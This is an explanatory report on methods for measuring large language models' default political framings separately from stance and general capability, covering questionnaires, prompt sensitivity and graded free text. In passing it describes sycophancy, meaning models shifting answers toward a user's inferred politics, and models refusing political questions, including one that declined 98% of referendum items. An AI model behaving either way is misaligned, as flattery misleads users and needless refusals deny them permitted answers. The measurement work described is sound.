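# Designing evaluations that separate a language model's default political framings from its general capability

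## What a default political framing is and how it differs from capability

A default political framing is the way a large language model presents a public issue when nobody has asked for a slant. It covers what an answer puts first, what it leaves out and which words it uses. No short answer can include everything true about a subject, so every answer on a public issue has some framing. Researchers try to measure these defaults and trace them to their origin, often in the model's training data. They also want to know whether a model whose framing has changed is still as good at everything else, which is hard to show.

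Suppose a user asks how immigration affects the US economy. Here are two possible answers, both invented:

> Immigration makes the economy bigger. Newcomers fill jobs on farms, on building sites and in care homes, and they start businesses and pay taxes. Most studies find little long-run effect on the average wages of people born in the country. Some local governments face higher school costs at first.

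> Different people bear the costs and receive the gains of immigration. Local governments pay for schooling, often years before the tax revenue arrives, and workers without a high-school diploma face the most competition for jobs. The economy as a whole grows, though much of the gain goes to the immigrants.

The growth answer and the local-costs answer are both accurate and competent, and neither contradicts what the other puts first. They differ in which facts come first and which come at the end as a concession.

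A model's stance is the side it takes on a proposition, such as "the US should admit fewer immigrants." Neither the growth answer nor the local-costs answer takes a side on this proposition. A questionnaire that measured only agreement or disagreement might well record the same response from a model that always wrote the first answer and one that always wrote the second.

The answers differ in their framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, an essay on political communication, described framing as selection and salience, in which a writer picks out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and makes them prominent in the text. According to *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, a web page that excerpts the essay, Entman also thought a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a treatment. The growth answer contains hardly any problem beyond some early school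 bills. In the local-costs answer, the problem is that the wrong people pay the bill, and a reader can guess at remedies (federal money for schools, or fewer arrivals), although neither appears in the answer.

*Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the distinction to eleven open models. It measured stance separately from framing, and divided framing into content (which aspects, people and institutions a text mentions) and style (whether the wording about them is positive or negative). Models that agreed on a topic still stressed different details in headlines about it. A model's stance and the material it selects can even lean in opposite directions. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the think tank Brookings gave two political quizzes to Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. Its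 answers were liberal on both, but the few outlets it cited were conservative.

A political framing is a model's default only if neither the user nor the operator (whoever deploys the model in a product) has asked for a slant. If a model writes a fierce speech against immigration on request, the speech shows that the model can follow instructions, but it isn't evidence of the model's default framing.

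General capability is how well a model performs tasks that have no political content, such as mathematics, coding, reading and factual recall. The two immigration answers take much the same skill to write, so in principle a developer could replace one with the other without any loss of capability. The distinction is less clear when a model omits a fact. It may leave out the cost of schooling because it gives that fact low priority, or because it never learned it. Readers can't tell which from the answer alone, but asking the model directly what immigration costs school districts will usually settle it.

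### Where a framing can enter

Developers build a chat model in stages, and a framing can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It picks up grammar, facts and habits of emphasis. If most articles on immigration in the corpus open with labour shortages, the model becomes more likely to open that way too. The result is a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. Brookings researchers attribute the liberal lean of mainstream chatbots partly to Reddit and Wikipedia, which is plausible, but their quizzes could not test it.

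Developers also curate the data, which means they choose, remove, add or reweight documents in the corpus. Curation can have a political effect even when that isn't its purpose. For example, a filter built only to remove badly written pages may remove more of one side's pages than the other's. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and a researcher with access to them can look for the point at which a framing appeared.

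Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations and preferences, often ratings from people who compare answers. If the raters mark the growth answer higher, the assistant will tend to write it, whatever the corpus favoured. An operator can also influence framing through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that the user may not see. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that Anthropic's system prompt for Claude includes an instruction to use neutral terminology. An instruction like that can change a model's wording the same day, without changing the model itself.

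It is hard to tell from the outside which stage a framing came from. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix this in the morning, and the next day's version answered low fertility. Brookings researchers thought the most likely reason for Grok's political changes was fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. But an edited system prompt could also have produced the overnight change, and the two answers are not enough to tell which caused it.

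### Three claims that need separate evidence

When researchers retrain a model on curated documents and report a new framing with no loss of capability, they claim that the framing changed, that general capability did not, and that the data curation caused the change.

To show that the framing changed, evaluators have to ask the model the same questions before and after, many times and in several wordings. Answers vary from one run to the next, so a single before-and-after pair is not enough. When Brookings researchers asked Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, each quiz question three times, its responses differed on 42.5% of the questions.

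Researchers learn little about a model's capability from political questions, however many they ask. They need tests without political content and a way to show that capability has stayed the same, which most statistical tests don't do. Suppose a retrained model scores three points lower on a mathematics test that has too few questions to detect a drop of less than five points. The researchers could correctly report "no significant difference", but this would be poor evidence that the model had lost nothing. In an equivalence test, they instead fix a margin in advance, perhaps one point, and must show that the difference is smaller than that.

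Testing the causal claim requires a second model for comparison. Almost any further training may change a model's answers, if only because the new text is more recent or better written than the old. Researchers therefore train another copy on a matched control corpus, which replaces the curated text with text similar in topic, length, quality and date but without the slant under study. Without this control, a shift could have several other explanations, including a changed prompt. Researchers also repeat both runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, to see how much the results vary by chance.

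Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A model that can no longer recall the statistics on school costs will stop mentioning them, so its framing has changed and its capability has fallen. A new system prompt may change how a model presents immigration without changing its mathematical ability or its training data. According to Roytburg, Anthropic both trained Claude to be even-handed and rewrote its system prompt, so nobody outside the company can attribute the resulting score to either change alone.

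### What goes into a score

Researchers never observe a model's tendency directly. They observe a score, and four things go into it:

observed score = tendency + effect of the prompt and inferred asker + effect of task ability + scoring error

Adding the parts is a simplification because they interact, but the formula is a useful reminder that a score can change while the tendency stays the same.

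A prompt's wording carries clues about who is asking. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which each question comes in five versions, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The company's models stayed close to its standard of objectivity when the wording was neutral or mildly slanted, but drifted from it when the wording was charged, especially when it was charged liberal. Some of that drift may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what it infers the user wants to hear. Researchers can measure this effect with paired prompts, two requests that are alike except that they come from opposing political sides. Using the same prompts before and after retraining does not remove the effect from the comparison, because retraining may make the model more sycophantic, in which case the same wording shifts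 its answers more.

Task ability matters most in a forced-choice test, in which the model must pick one of a fixed set of answers. In the Brookings test, Arya often garbled its options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly" or "ly agreeStrong". Suppose a model picks the left-leaning option on 70 questions out of 100 and the right-leaning option on 30, a net lean of 40. After retraining, it garbles one answer in five, at the same rate on both sides, and the scoring software counts the garbled answers as neutral. The tally becomes 56 to 24, a net lean of 32, so the model seems to have moved towards the centre even though its legible answers still split 70 to 30.

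Answers are often scored by a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. The grader can have a political lean of its own, which introduces scoring error. Scoring more answers averages out the grader's random errors but does not remove its lean. A small positive score is also weak evidence of slant, because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard did not score zero under its strict criteria.

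### Procurement rules and the meaning of "neutral"

A model's default political framing now matters commercially and legally. Developers publish neutrality scores for their models. For example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness. The US government has also begun to include neutrality requirements in its contracts.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319), which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, restricts federal agencies to models built under two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily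 see them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or evaluations.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo dated December 11, 2025, turned the order into instructions for agencies and gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, summary documents on the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to give feedback. They may also request the results of the vendor's bias tests, such as tests with paired prompts, and details of pretraining, post-training and system prompts. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. The memo lapses after two years unless the office's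 director decides otherwise.

Agencies have since taken different approaches. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to contracting officers, comes closest to addressing default framing. Under its model clause, unless a user explicitly requests a perspective, a system's default responses must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint, and must not "intentionally embed partisan framing in generic informational queries". Contractors must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible.

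The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, softened its language instead. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency's new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and requires reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors have seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias or that degrades performance, so they have reason to measure both. The clause takes effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. In a memo dated the next day, the Pentagon offered contract templates and told buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, according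 to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

The wording of these rules affects what a test can establish. The order's rule for developers depends on what they intended, which a model's answers cannot show, since a model may lean one way because of what the web happened to contain. The Department of Energy clause depends partly on output, so an unintended lean could breach it.

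Evaluators also have no agreed definition of "neutral" to test against. Brookings researchers found none that was widely accepted across disciplines, and they cite Stanford researchers who point out that even moderate positions are political. When the General Services Administration circulated an earlier draft of its clause, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations objected that the draft used the terms "objectivity" and "historical accuracy" without explaining how developers should measure them.

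An evaluator has to choose a reference point and state it, because the same answer can pass against one and fail against another. The growth answer fails if neutral means equal space for benefits and drawbacks, since it gives drawbacks only one sentence in three. It may pass if neutral means in proportion to the research, provided the research favours growth that heavily. If neutral means matching public opinion, the result would depend on the country and the year. If neutral means treating opposing sides alike, the evaluator can't judge the growth answer by itself and also needs replies to a pair of opposed requests. Bang and colleagues thought it exceedingly difficult to establish what a model should say, so for framing they compared models with one another. That method shows differences between models but would miss a lean that all of them shared.

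Researchers who study a change in framing have the easier option of using the same model before the change as the reference. They can then report that the retrained model leads with local costs more often than it did before, and this finding holds under any definition of neutral. They do need a standard of neutrality to judge whether the change is an improvement.

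## Questionnaires and forced-choice tests

Most studies of a model's politics use a forced-choice questionnaire written for people and software that converts the answers into a political position. These tests cost little to run, need no grader, and can be repeated with the same items before and after a model is retrained. They measure stance, but the score also depends on how the researcher asks the questions and on the model's reading ability.

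### How answers become scores

The Political Compass, an online quiz from 2001, has 62 propositions with four possible answers each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places the respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), both running from −10 to +10. The weights are secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers and inferred the weights from the resulting coordinates. Eighteen propositions affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis, and one affects neither. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47, so reversing two economic answers can move a model by more than two points. The centre of the compass is the point where the weights cancel out,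 and there is no reason to think it matches the position of the average voter in any country.

Voting-advice applications match a voter's answers on current policies to those of parties or candidates. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave the Swiss application, Smartvote, to 66 models and compared them with 184 members of parliament. One item asks whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. "Yes" scores 100, "rather yes" 75, "rather no" 25 and "no" 0. Agreement between a model and a party is then

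agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

Suppose a model answers "rather yes" and a politician answered "yes". The difference is 25, its square is 625, and agreement on this item is 93.75. If the politician had answered "no", the difference would be 75 and agreement would be 43.75. Barmettler averaged the squared differences over 67 items and all of a party's members.

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote "for" or "against" motions that politicians had voted on in parliament. They used 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, and coded votes for as 1, votes against as −1 and, in Spain, abstentions as 0. The motions have no left or right labels, so the researchers fitted a regression that uses each party's votes to predict the positions political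 scientists gave it in an expert survey. They then applied the regression to the models' votes to place the models alongside the parties.

Opinion surveys record the answers of thousands of people, so a researcher can compare a model's full distribution of answers with theirs. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. For each question, they measured the probability a model gave each option and compared this distribution with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats.

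They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance. Picture each distribution as earth piled up on the answer options, which stand in a row. The distance is the least work it takes to turn one set of piles into the other, where carrying all the earth one option along counts as 1. Santurkar and colleagues divided the distance by its maximum (3 for a question with four options) and subtracted the result from 1, which gives an alignment score between 0 and 1. Here is an invented example:

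| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Distance from supporters | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party supporters | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% | | |
| Model A | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.7 | 0.10 |

For Model A, 40% of the answers have to move one step, so the distance is 0.4. For Model B, 70% have to move two steps and 30% one step, so the distance is 1.7. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of opinion simulation, compares this measure with total variation distance, which ignores the order of the options. Total variation would give Models B and C the same score because neither shares any answers with the supporters, even though B is closer to them.

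Alignment can fall even if a model's most likely answer stays the same. If a model matches the 70/30 split exactly and retraining makes it answer "strongly agree" every time, its distance rises from 0 to 0.3. Something like this may have happened in the 2023 study. OpenAI's base model davinci was about equally aligned with conservatives (0.773) and liberals (0.774). OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was post-trained with human feedback, was closer to liberals (0.721) than to conservatives (0.683), but further from both than davinci. Its answers had lost most of their spread, with approval of Joe Biden above 99%.

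### Where the models land

Nearly all models score left of centre on questionnaires. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar quizzes, ten times each. They reported that 96.3% of placements fell in the libertarian-left quadrant, which corresponds to 25 of the 26 models. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was slightly left on economics and slightly authoritarian on social issues.

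A model in this "libertarian" quadrant probably gives progressive answers on cultural questions, but it may have no particular objection to a strong state. Across the models, the compass's social axis correlated strongly (0.72) with a separate quiz's measure of cultural progressivism, but almost not at all (0.03) with its measure of attitudes to authority.

Chen and colleagues also found a lean to the left using parliamentary votes. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-conservative and far-right ones. On the map, the models in the Netherlands sat close to the progressive parties on economics but much nearer to moderate and mildly traditional parties on social and cultural issues. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 2, were small or old by 2026 standards, so the result may not hold for current ones.

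In Barmettler's results, the models agreed most with the left on Smartvote, as usual, but when eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, they agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. The models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the centrist Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points lower on the referendums. Going from four answer options to two explains some of the change in the size of this gap, but not the change in its direction.

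Barmettler's explanation is that questionnaires are abstract and referendums are concrete. That can't fully explain the difference, because parliamentary motions are also concrete and the models in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish study still leaned left. Two other things may have pulled the Swiss scores towards the centre. First, Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so a habit of voting no explains their votes better than ideology does. Second, GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 47 of the 48 votes. Some of those votes took place as early as 2021, so its apparent centrism may partly reflect memory of the results.

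Naming the party nearest to a model is even riskier. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models with eight Swedish parties on 97 propositions. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but the gaps were tiny. On a scale from −2 to +2, Claude was on average 1.48 away from the Social Democrats and 1.54 from the Centre Party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

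### How much the test moves the score

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism of these tests. According to Sakhawat and colleagues' summary, the same model's compass score changed when researchers paraphrased the prompt slightly or changed how strictly the model had to choose an option. If so, a published score may depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

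In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues measured how large such effects are. They tested eight open models, four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, in 14 languages. For each model they drew 300 combinations of language, introductory text, instruction wording, answer labels, option order and other features of the prompt, and put all 62 propositions to the model under every combination. They repeated this at three levels of numerical precision. The larger models were left-libertarian on average, but their coordinates moved with the test:

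- Language was one of the strongest influences and often shifted a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points.
- Instruction wording, answer labels and option order also had measurable effects in most models. Lower numerical precision, which developers use to save memory, mattered least in the larger ones.
- One introductory text told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this text moved the social coordinate by 0.59 to 3.12 points, depending on the model.
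- Qwen models landed 0.33 points further left on economics in the mode where they reason before answering. In that mode their scores also varied less from prompt to prompt, so a steadier score isn't necessarily a better estimate of the same position.

A single pass through the questionnaire uses only one of these combinations, so the researcher can't tell how much the result depends on it. The score also varies by chance. According to the reconstructed weights, a model that guessed every answer would get economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a single pass could make it look clearly left-wing or right-wing. Setting the model to always give its most probable answer makes the score repeatable, but Debevc and colleagues found that this also made it more sensitive to the prompt, so the uncertainty remained.

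The audit of 26 models seems to contradict this. In its test of seven models with ten different opening phrases for the quiz questions, phrasing explained less than 2% of the variance in scores, while the identity of the model explained more than 90%. One reason is that the phrases were close synonyms, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". Language, answer format and option order stayed the same. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), which fixed the wording and varied the persona the model was told to adopt, attributed more of the variance to the persona than to the identity of the model.

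A share of variance also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose the positions of several models have a standard deviation of 2 points, and changes of wording add variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. Wording then accounts for 0.09 out of 4.09, or about 2% of the variance. Researchers can ignore it if they want to rank the models, but not if they are looking for a shift of half a point in one retrained model.

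### The order of the answers

Many models favour an option because of its position in the list. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model which ignored the propositions on the Political Compass and always picked the first option would score 4.36 points from the centre of the social axis.

Real models are less extreme, but the effect can be large. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved mean answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the underlying model was small. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a systematic effect of option order in every model tested on 134 four-option opinion questions. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), Fuentes-Jofre and Candia had models play voters from Chile, France and Brazil who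 chose between two policy proposals. Swapping the proposals' positions changed 12.3% to 31.2% of the choices. In the French and Brazilian data, Gemma and Qwen favoured whichever proposal was labelled A, while Ministral favoured B.

Such flips distort scores less when they go in both directions. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political-science replications, had a model compare pairs of statements in both orders. The model reversed its choice on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, yet the final scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982. This high correlation shows that order barely changed the ranking of the statements, but it can't rule out a shift that affects all scores equally, which could be mistaken for a political lean. When the researchers repeated 493 identical requests, the model chose the same winner 98.6% of the time, so repeating requests without swapping the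 order would have missed most of the instability.

### When low ability looks like neutrality

Suppose a model's true stance is −0.6 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). When it understands an item it answers in line with that stance, and when it misreads one it answers at random. Random answers average zero, so

expected score = share of items understood × true stance

If the model understands half the items, it scores 0.5 × −0.6 = −0.30. If it understands 90%, it scores −0.54. Better comprehension alone moves the score 0.24 points to the left, and a reader who saw only the two scores would conclude that the model had become more left-wing. Conversely, if retraining damages the model's comprehension, its score moves from −0.54 to −0.30, and the developer may mistakenly announce that the model is now more neutral.

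Debevc and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, landed near the centre of the political compass. It chose one of the two "strongly" options on 79% of economic items, so its answers were not moderate, but they pointed left and right equally often, as they would if it were guessing. In the version with 27 billion parameters, 71% of economic answers pointed left, and the share also rose with size among the Qwen models.

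*Large Means Left* (2025) reports that, in tests with Germany's Wahl-O-Mat voting-advice tool, left-wing bias increases with parameter count. Larger models may actually lean further left, but they also understand the test statements better, which would produce the same pattern even if all the models had the same underlying stance.

To tell the two apart, an evaluator can test comprehension, for example by asking the model to restate each proposition or to say which side of politics would normally support it. If the model understands 90% of the items, dividing −0.54 by 0.9 recovers the stance of −0.6. This correction is rough because it assumes that the items the model misreads are no different politically from the rest, and that its mistakes cancel out. They won't cancel if the model agrees with whatever it fails to understand, because agreement pushes the score one way on 31 of the compass's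 social items and the other way on only 12.

Missing answers, like garbled ones, pull a score towards the centre if the software counts them as neutral. Barmettler replaced unreadable Smartvote answers with 50, the neutral midpoint, and the main result held when Barmettler tried other values. In the referendum test, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions in the main condition, and Barmettler left it out of the analysis. If its refusals had counted as neutral answers, it would have looked almost perfectly balanced.

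The rate of non-answers can also depend on the language. In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), most models took clear positions on 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements in German but chose "neutral" more often in English. A researcher who tested only in English might have called them centrist.

### Ways to make the score more reliable

Asking each item in several wordings and averaging the answers reduces the influence of any one phrase. The paraphrases should differ in more than their opening words, and the study should report how much the answers vary between them. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) had models react to politicians' posts through five multiple-choice prompts and two free-text replies. It kept a case only if at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed, none took the opposing side, and the free-text replies did not contradict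 them. This filter removes unstable answers but makes the model look more consistent than it is, so a study that uses one should report how many cases it dropped.

**Negations.** *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that multiple-choice answers may reflect a habit of agreeing. Researchers can estimate this habit by pairing each proposition with its negation, such as "The US should admit fewer immigrants" and "The US should not admit fewer immigrants". On a scale from −1 (disagree) to +1 (agree):

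stance = (answer to original − answer to negation) / 2

habit of agreeing = (answer to original + answer to negation) / 2

If a model scores +0.2 on the original and +0.6 on the negation, its stance is −0.2 and its tendency to agree is +0.4. The original item alone would have put the model on the wrong side of the issue. However, negated sentences are harder to read, so a weak model may fail this test for lack of ability. The two statements must also be true opposites. "The US should admit more immigrants" would not work as the negation, because someone who wants to keep the current number would reject both.

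**Reversed options.** In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers gave models the Political Compass with "agree" listed first and then with "disagree" first, and averaged the results. Debevc and colleagues also reversed the answer labels, since some models prefer a particular letter wherever it appears. Averaging over these versions cancels a preference for a position or a letter, but not a tendency to agree, because a model with that tendency picks "agree" wherever it is listed.

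Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answer varies when the prompt stays the same. If the developer exposes the probabilities the model assigns to each answer option, researchers can use those instead, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Neither method shows how the answer would change under a different prompt, so researchers should spread the repeats across different wordings and option orders.

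A mean score of zero can come from moderate answers, strong answers that cancel out, guessing, or refusals that the software counted as neutral. To tell these apart, readers need the spread across prompts, the share of items the model answered consistently, and the share of missing answers, ideally broken down by whether the item favours the left or the right.

To test whether retraining changed a model, analysts should give both versions exactly the same prompts and compare the answers item by item. It also helps to estimate each version's response habits separately, because retraining may strengthen a preference for the first option or increase sycophancy, which *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) examines.

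### What these tests can show

A well-run forced-choice test can show whether a model takes one side more often on a given set of propositions, and whether that tendency changed after retraining. Generalising beyond those propositions is risky, as the Swiss referendums showed. Sakhawat and colleagues also tested whether the quiz scores of their 26 models predicted their mistakes in labelling the political slant of 1,063 news articles. They found no statistically significant relationship, though with only 26 models they could have missed a weak one.

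Questionnaires and forced-choice tests largely cannot measure a model's framing, because the test's author has already chosen the issue, the wording and the possible answers, and the model only picks one. Chen and colleagues deliberately removed framing from the Dutch motions they used. These motions usually open with a preamble and a list of considerations, which often contain persuasive language, so the researchers kept only the clauses that propose an action. This tests stance more cleanly, but it discards the part of a motion that most resembles a model's answer to an open question.

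A model retrained to lead with the local costs of immigration could therefore give the same questionnaire answers as before. Unchanged answers are still useful alongside a measure of framing, because they suggest that the retraining changed how the model presents the issue but not its stance.

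## Scoring the text that models write

To measure framing, researchers need text the model wrote itself. They ask it for headlines, essays or answers to open questions, and then people, software or a model grader score the text. These requests are closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, and the scores can capture emphasis and wording. But the scores also depend on the scoring rules and on who or what applies them.

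### Coding content and style

Bang and colleagues asked their eleven models for news headlines, because a headline condenses an article and sets its tone. They collected 1,000 headlines per model on each of ten policy topics, such as gun control, and four events, such as the war between Russia and Ukraine.

To estimate stance on same-sex marriage, for example, they also had each model write headlines that were openly for it and openly against it. Software then compared the meaning of every ordinary headline with both sets and found the closest match in each:

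stance = average similarity to the closest "for" headline − average similarity to the closest "against" headline

One version of Llama 2 scored 23% in favour of same-sex marriage but 3.2% against the death penalty. The models tended to be more liberal on reproductive rights and more conservative on immigration, which a single left-right score would have hidden. Each model wrote its own reference headlines, which weakens the method. If a model's headlines against same-sex marriage are so mild that they read like ordinary news, its neutral headlines will look more hostile than they are.

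For content, the researchers used 15 general frames political scientists developed for policy debates, including economics, morality, health and safety, and cultural identity. They also counted the people, places and organisations in each text and compared the counts with the average across models. Of three models they examined closely, only Jais, an Arabic-English model, had the United Arab Emirates among its ten most frequent names in headlines about same-sex marriage. For style, a classifier judged whether the wording about each name was positive, negative or neutral. These labels need interpretation because, for example, Jais and another model, Yi, wrote negatively about a "same-sex marriage ban", and criticism of a ban is favourable to same-sex marriage.

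General frames can also be too coarse. Both of the immigration answers at the start of this report would count mainly as economics, and the differences only appear with finer coding:

| Feature | Growth answer | Local-costs answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main general frame | Economics | Economics |
| First point | The economy grows | Costs and gains fall on different people |
| Last point | Early school costs | The economy grows, mostly to the immigrants' benefit |
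| Who is in the foreground | Newcomers who work and pay taxes | Local governments and low-skilled workers |

Researchers should choose such features before they read the retrained model's answers. Otherwise they can search the text until they find something that changed. They also need to account for length. If retraining makes answers shorter, the last point may disappear for that reason alone, and a coder would record an omission that has nothing to do with slant.

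### Realistic writing requests in a Swedish election

People often ask chatbots for help with an essay or a speech, but seldom for headlines. IssueBench, which Röttger, Hinck and colleagues published in 2026, builds its prompts from 3,916 writing templates derived from real user requests. Every model in their US tests leaned towards the Democratic Party, according to *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the September 2026 study that adapted IssueBench to Sweden's parliamentary election.

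The Swedish study combined 107 policy propositions with 77 templates, such as a policy brief, a letter or a social-media caption. Each combination had three versions, one that called the proposition a good idea, one that called it a bad idea, and a "neutral" one that did neither. This made 24,717 prompts for each of six models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4.3 and the GPT model then used for chat.

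A smaller Gemini model labelled each text from 1 (only arguments in favour) through 3 (neutral or ambivalent) to 5 (only arguments against), or as a refusal. The researchers converted the five labels to scores from +2 to −2 and averaged them over the templates, leaving out refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts with label 1, one with label 2, 25 with label 3, 17 with label 4 and 20 with label 5:

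position = (2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83.

Given the neutral prompts, the GPT model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 propositions. Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50 and DeepSeek on 38. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any proposition, which is odd because the list includes both raising and lowering taxes.

The likely reason is that the neutral prompts weren't neutral. In the researchers' own example, the neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a model that does as it is told will argue in favour. Two of the propositions allow a rough check because they point in opposite political directions: introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The table treats them as a proposition and its negation to separate stance from the habit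 of agreeing:

| | Third legal gender | Repeal the Act | Stance | Habit of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | −0.46 | +1.92 | −1.19 | +0.73 |
| Average of the other five | +0.83 | +0.79 | +0.02 | +0.81 |

The other five models had almost no average stance on gender recognition and argued for whichever proposition the prompt contained. Grok agreed nearly as readily but also leaned clearly conservative. The two propositions aren't exact opposites, since someone could want to replace the Act with a more liberal one. Still, much of the apparent support in this study is probably compliance with the prompt.

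Grok's difference from the others is harder to explain this way because all six models received the same prompts. The difference also appeared on migration and crime. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03.

The way the researchers coded party positions helps explain why the models were about equally far from all eight parties. They gave each party −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposition, never 0. A model that wrote balanced text would score 0 on every proposition, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's opinions. If a party answered "completely agree" or "completely disagree" half the time, the distance would be 1.5. The actual distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92. The party closest to a model that usually writes balanced text may just be the one with the mildest answers.

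Two technical problems add uncertainty. DeepSeek returned blank text for 7% of its prompts, nearly always because it had reached the length limit, and these blanks may be spread unevenly across the issues. The researchers also prepared 540 texts for two people to label independently as a check on the Gemini grader, but that check was unfinished when they published.

The labels record which side a text supports, so the study mainly measures stance in free text. A text favouring longer prison sentences could focus on victims or on public order and get the same label.

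### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI tried to capture framing more directly in its October 2025 evaluation. It took 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural debates and wrote five questions on each, about 500 in total, at the five levels of slant. Its GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers on five axes:

- **User invalidation:** the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
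- **User escalation:** the answer repeats and amplifies the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** the answer emphasises one legitimate perspective or omits others, although the user didn't ask for one side.
- **Political refusal:** the model declines to answer without a valid reason.

The grader then gave an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The company reported that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. When bias appeared, it was usually personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation.

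Asymmetric coverage is the axis closest to default framing, while personal expression is closer to stance. Because the overall score combines them, it could fall when a model stops volunteering opinions, even if its coverage is as lopsided as before. The overall score also doesn't show direction, so a score of 0.1 could mean a lean to the left, to the right or some of each. Researchers studying framing therefore need the score for each axis and a record of which side the coverage favoured.

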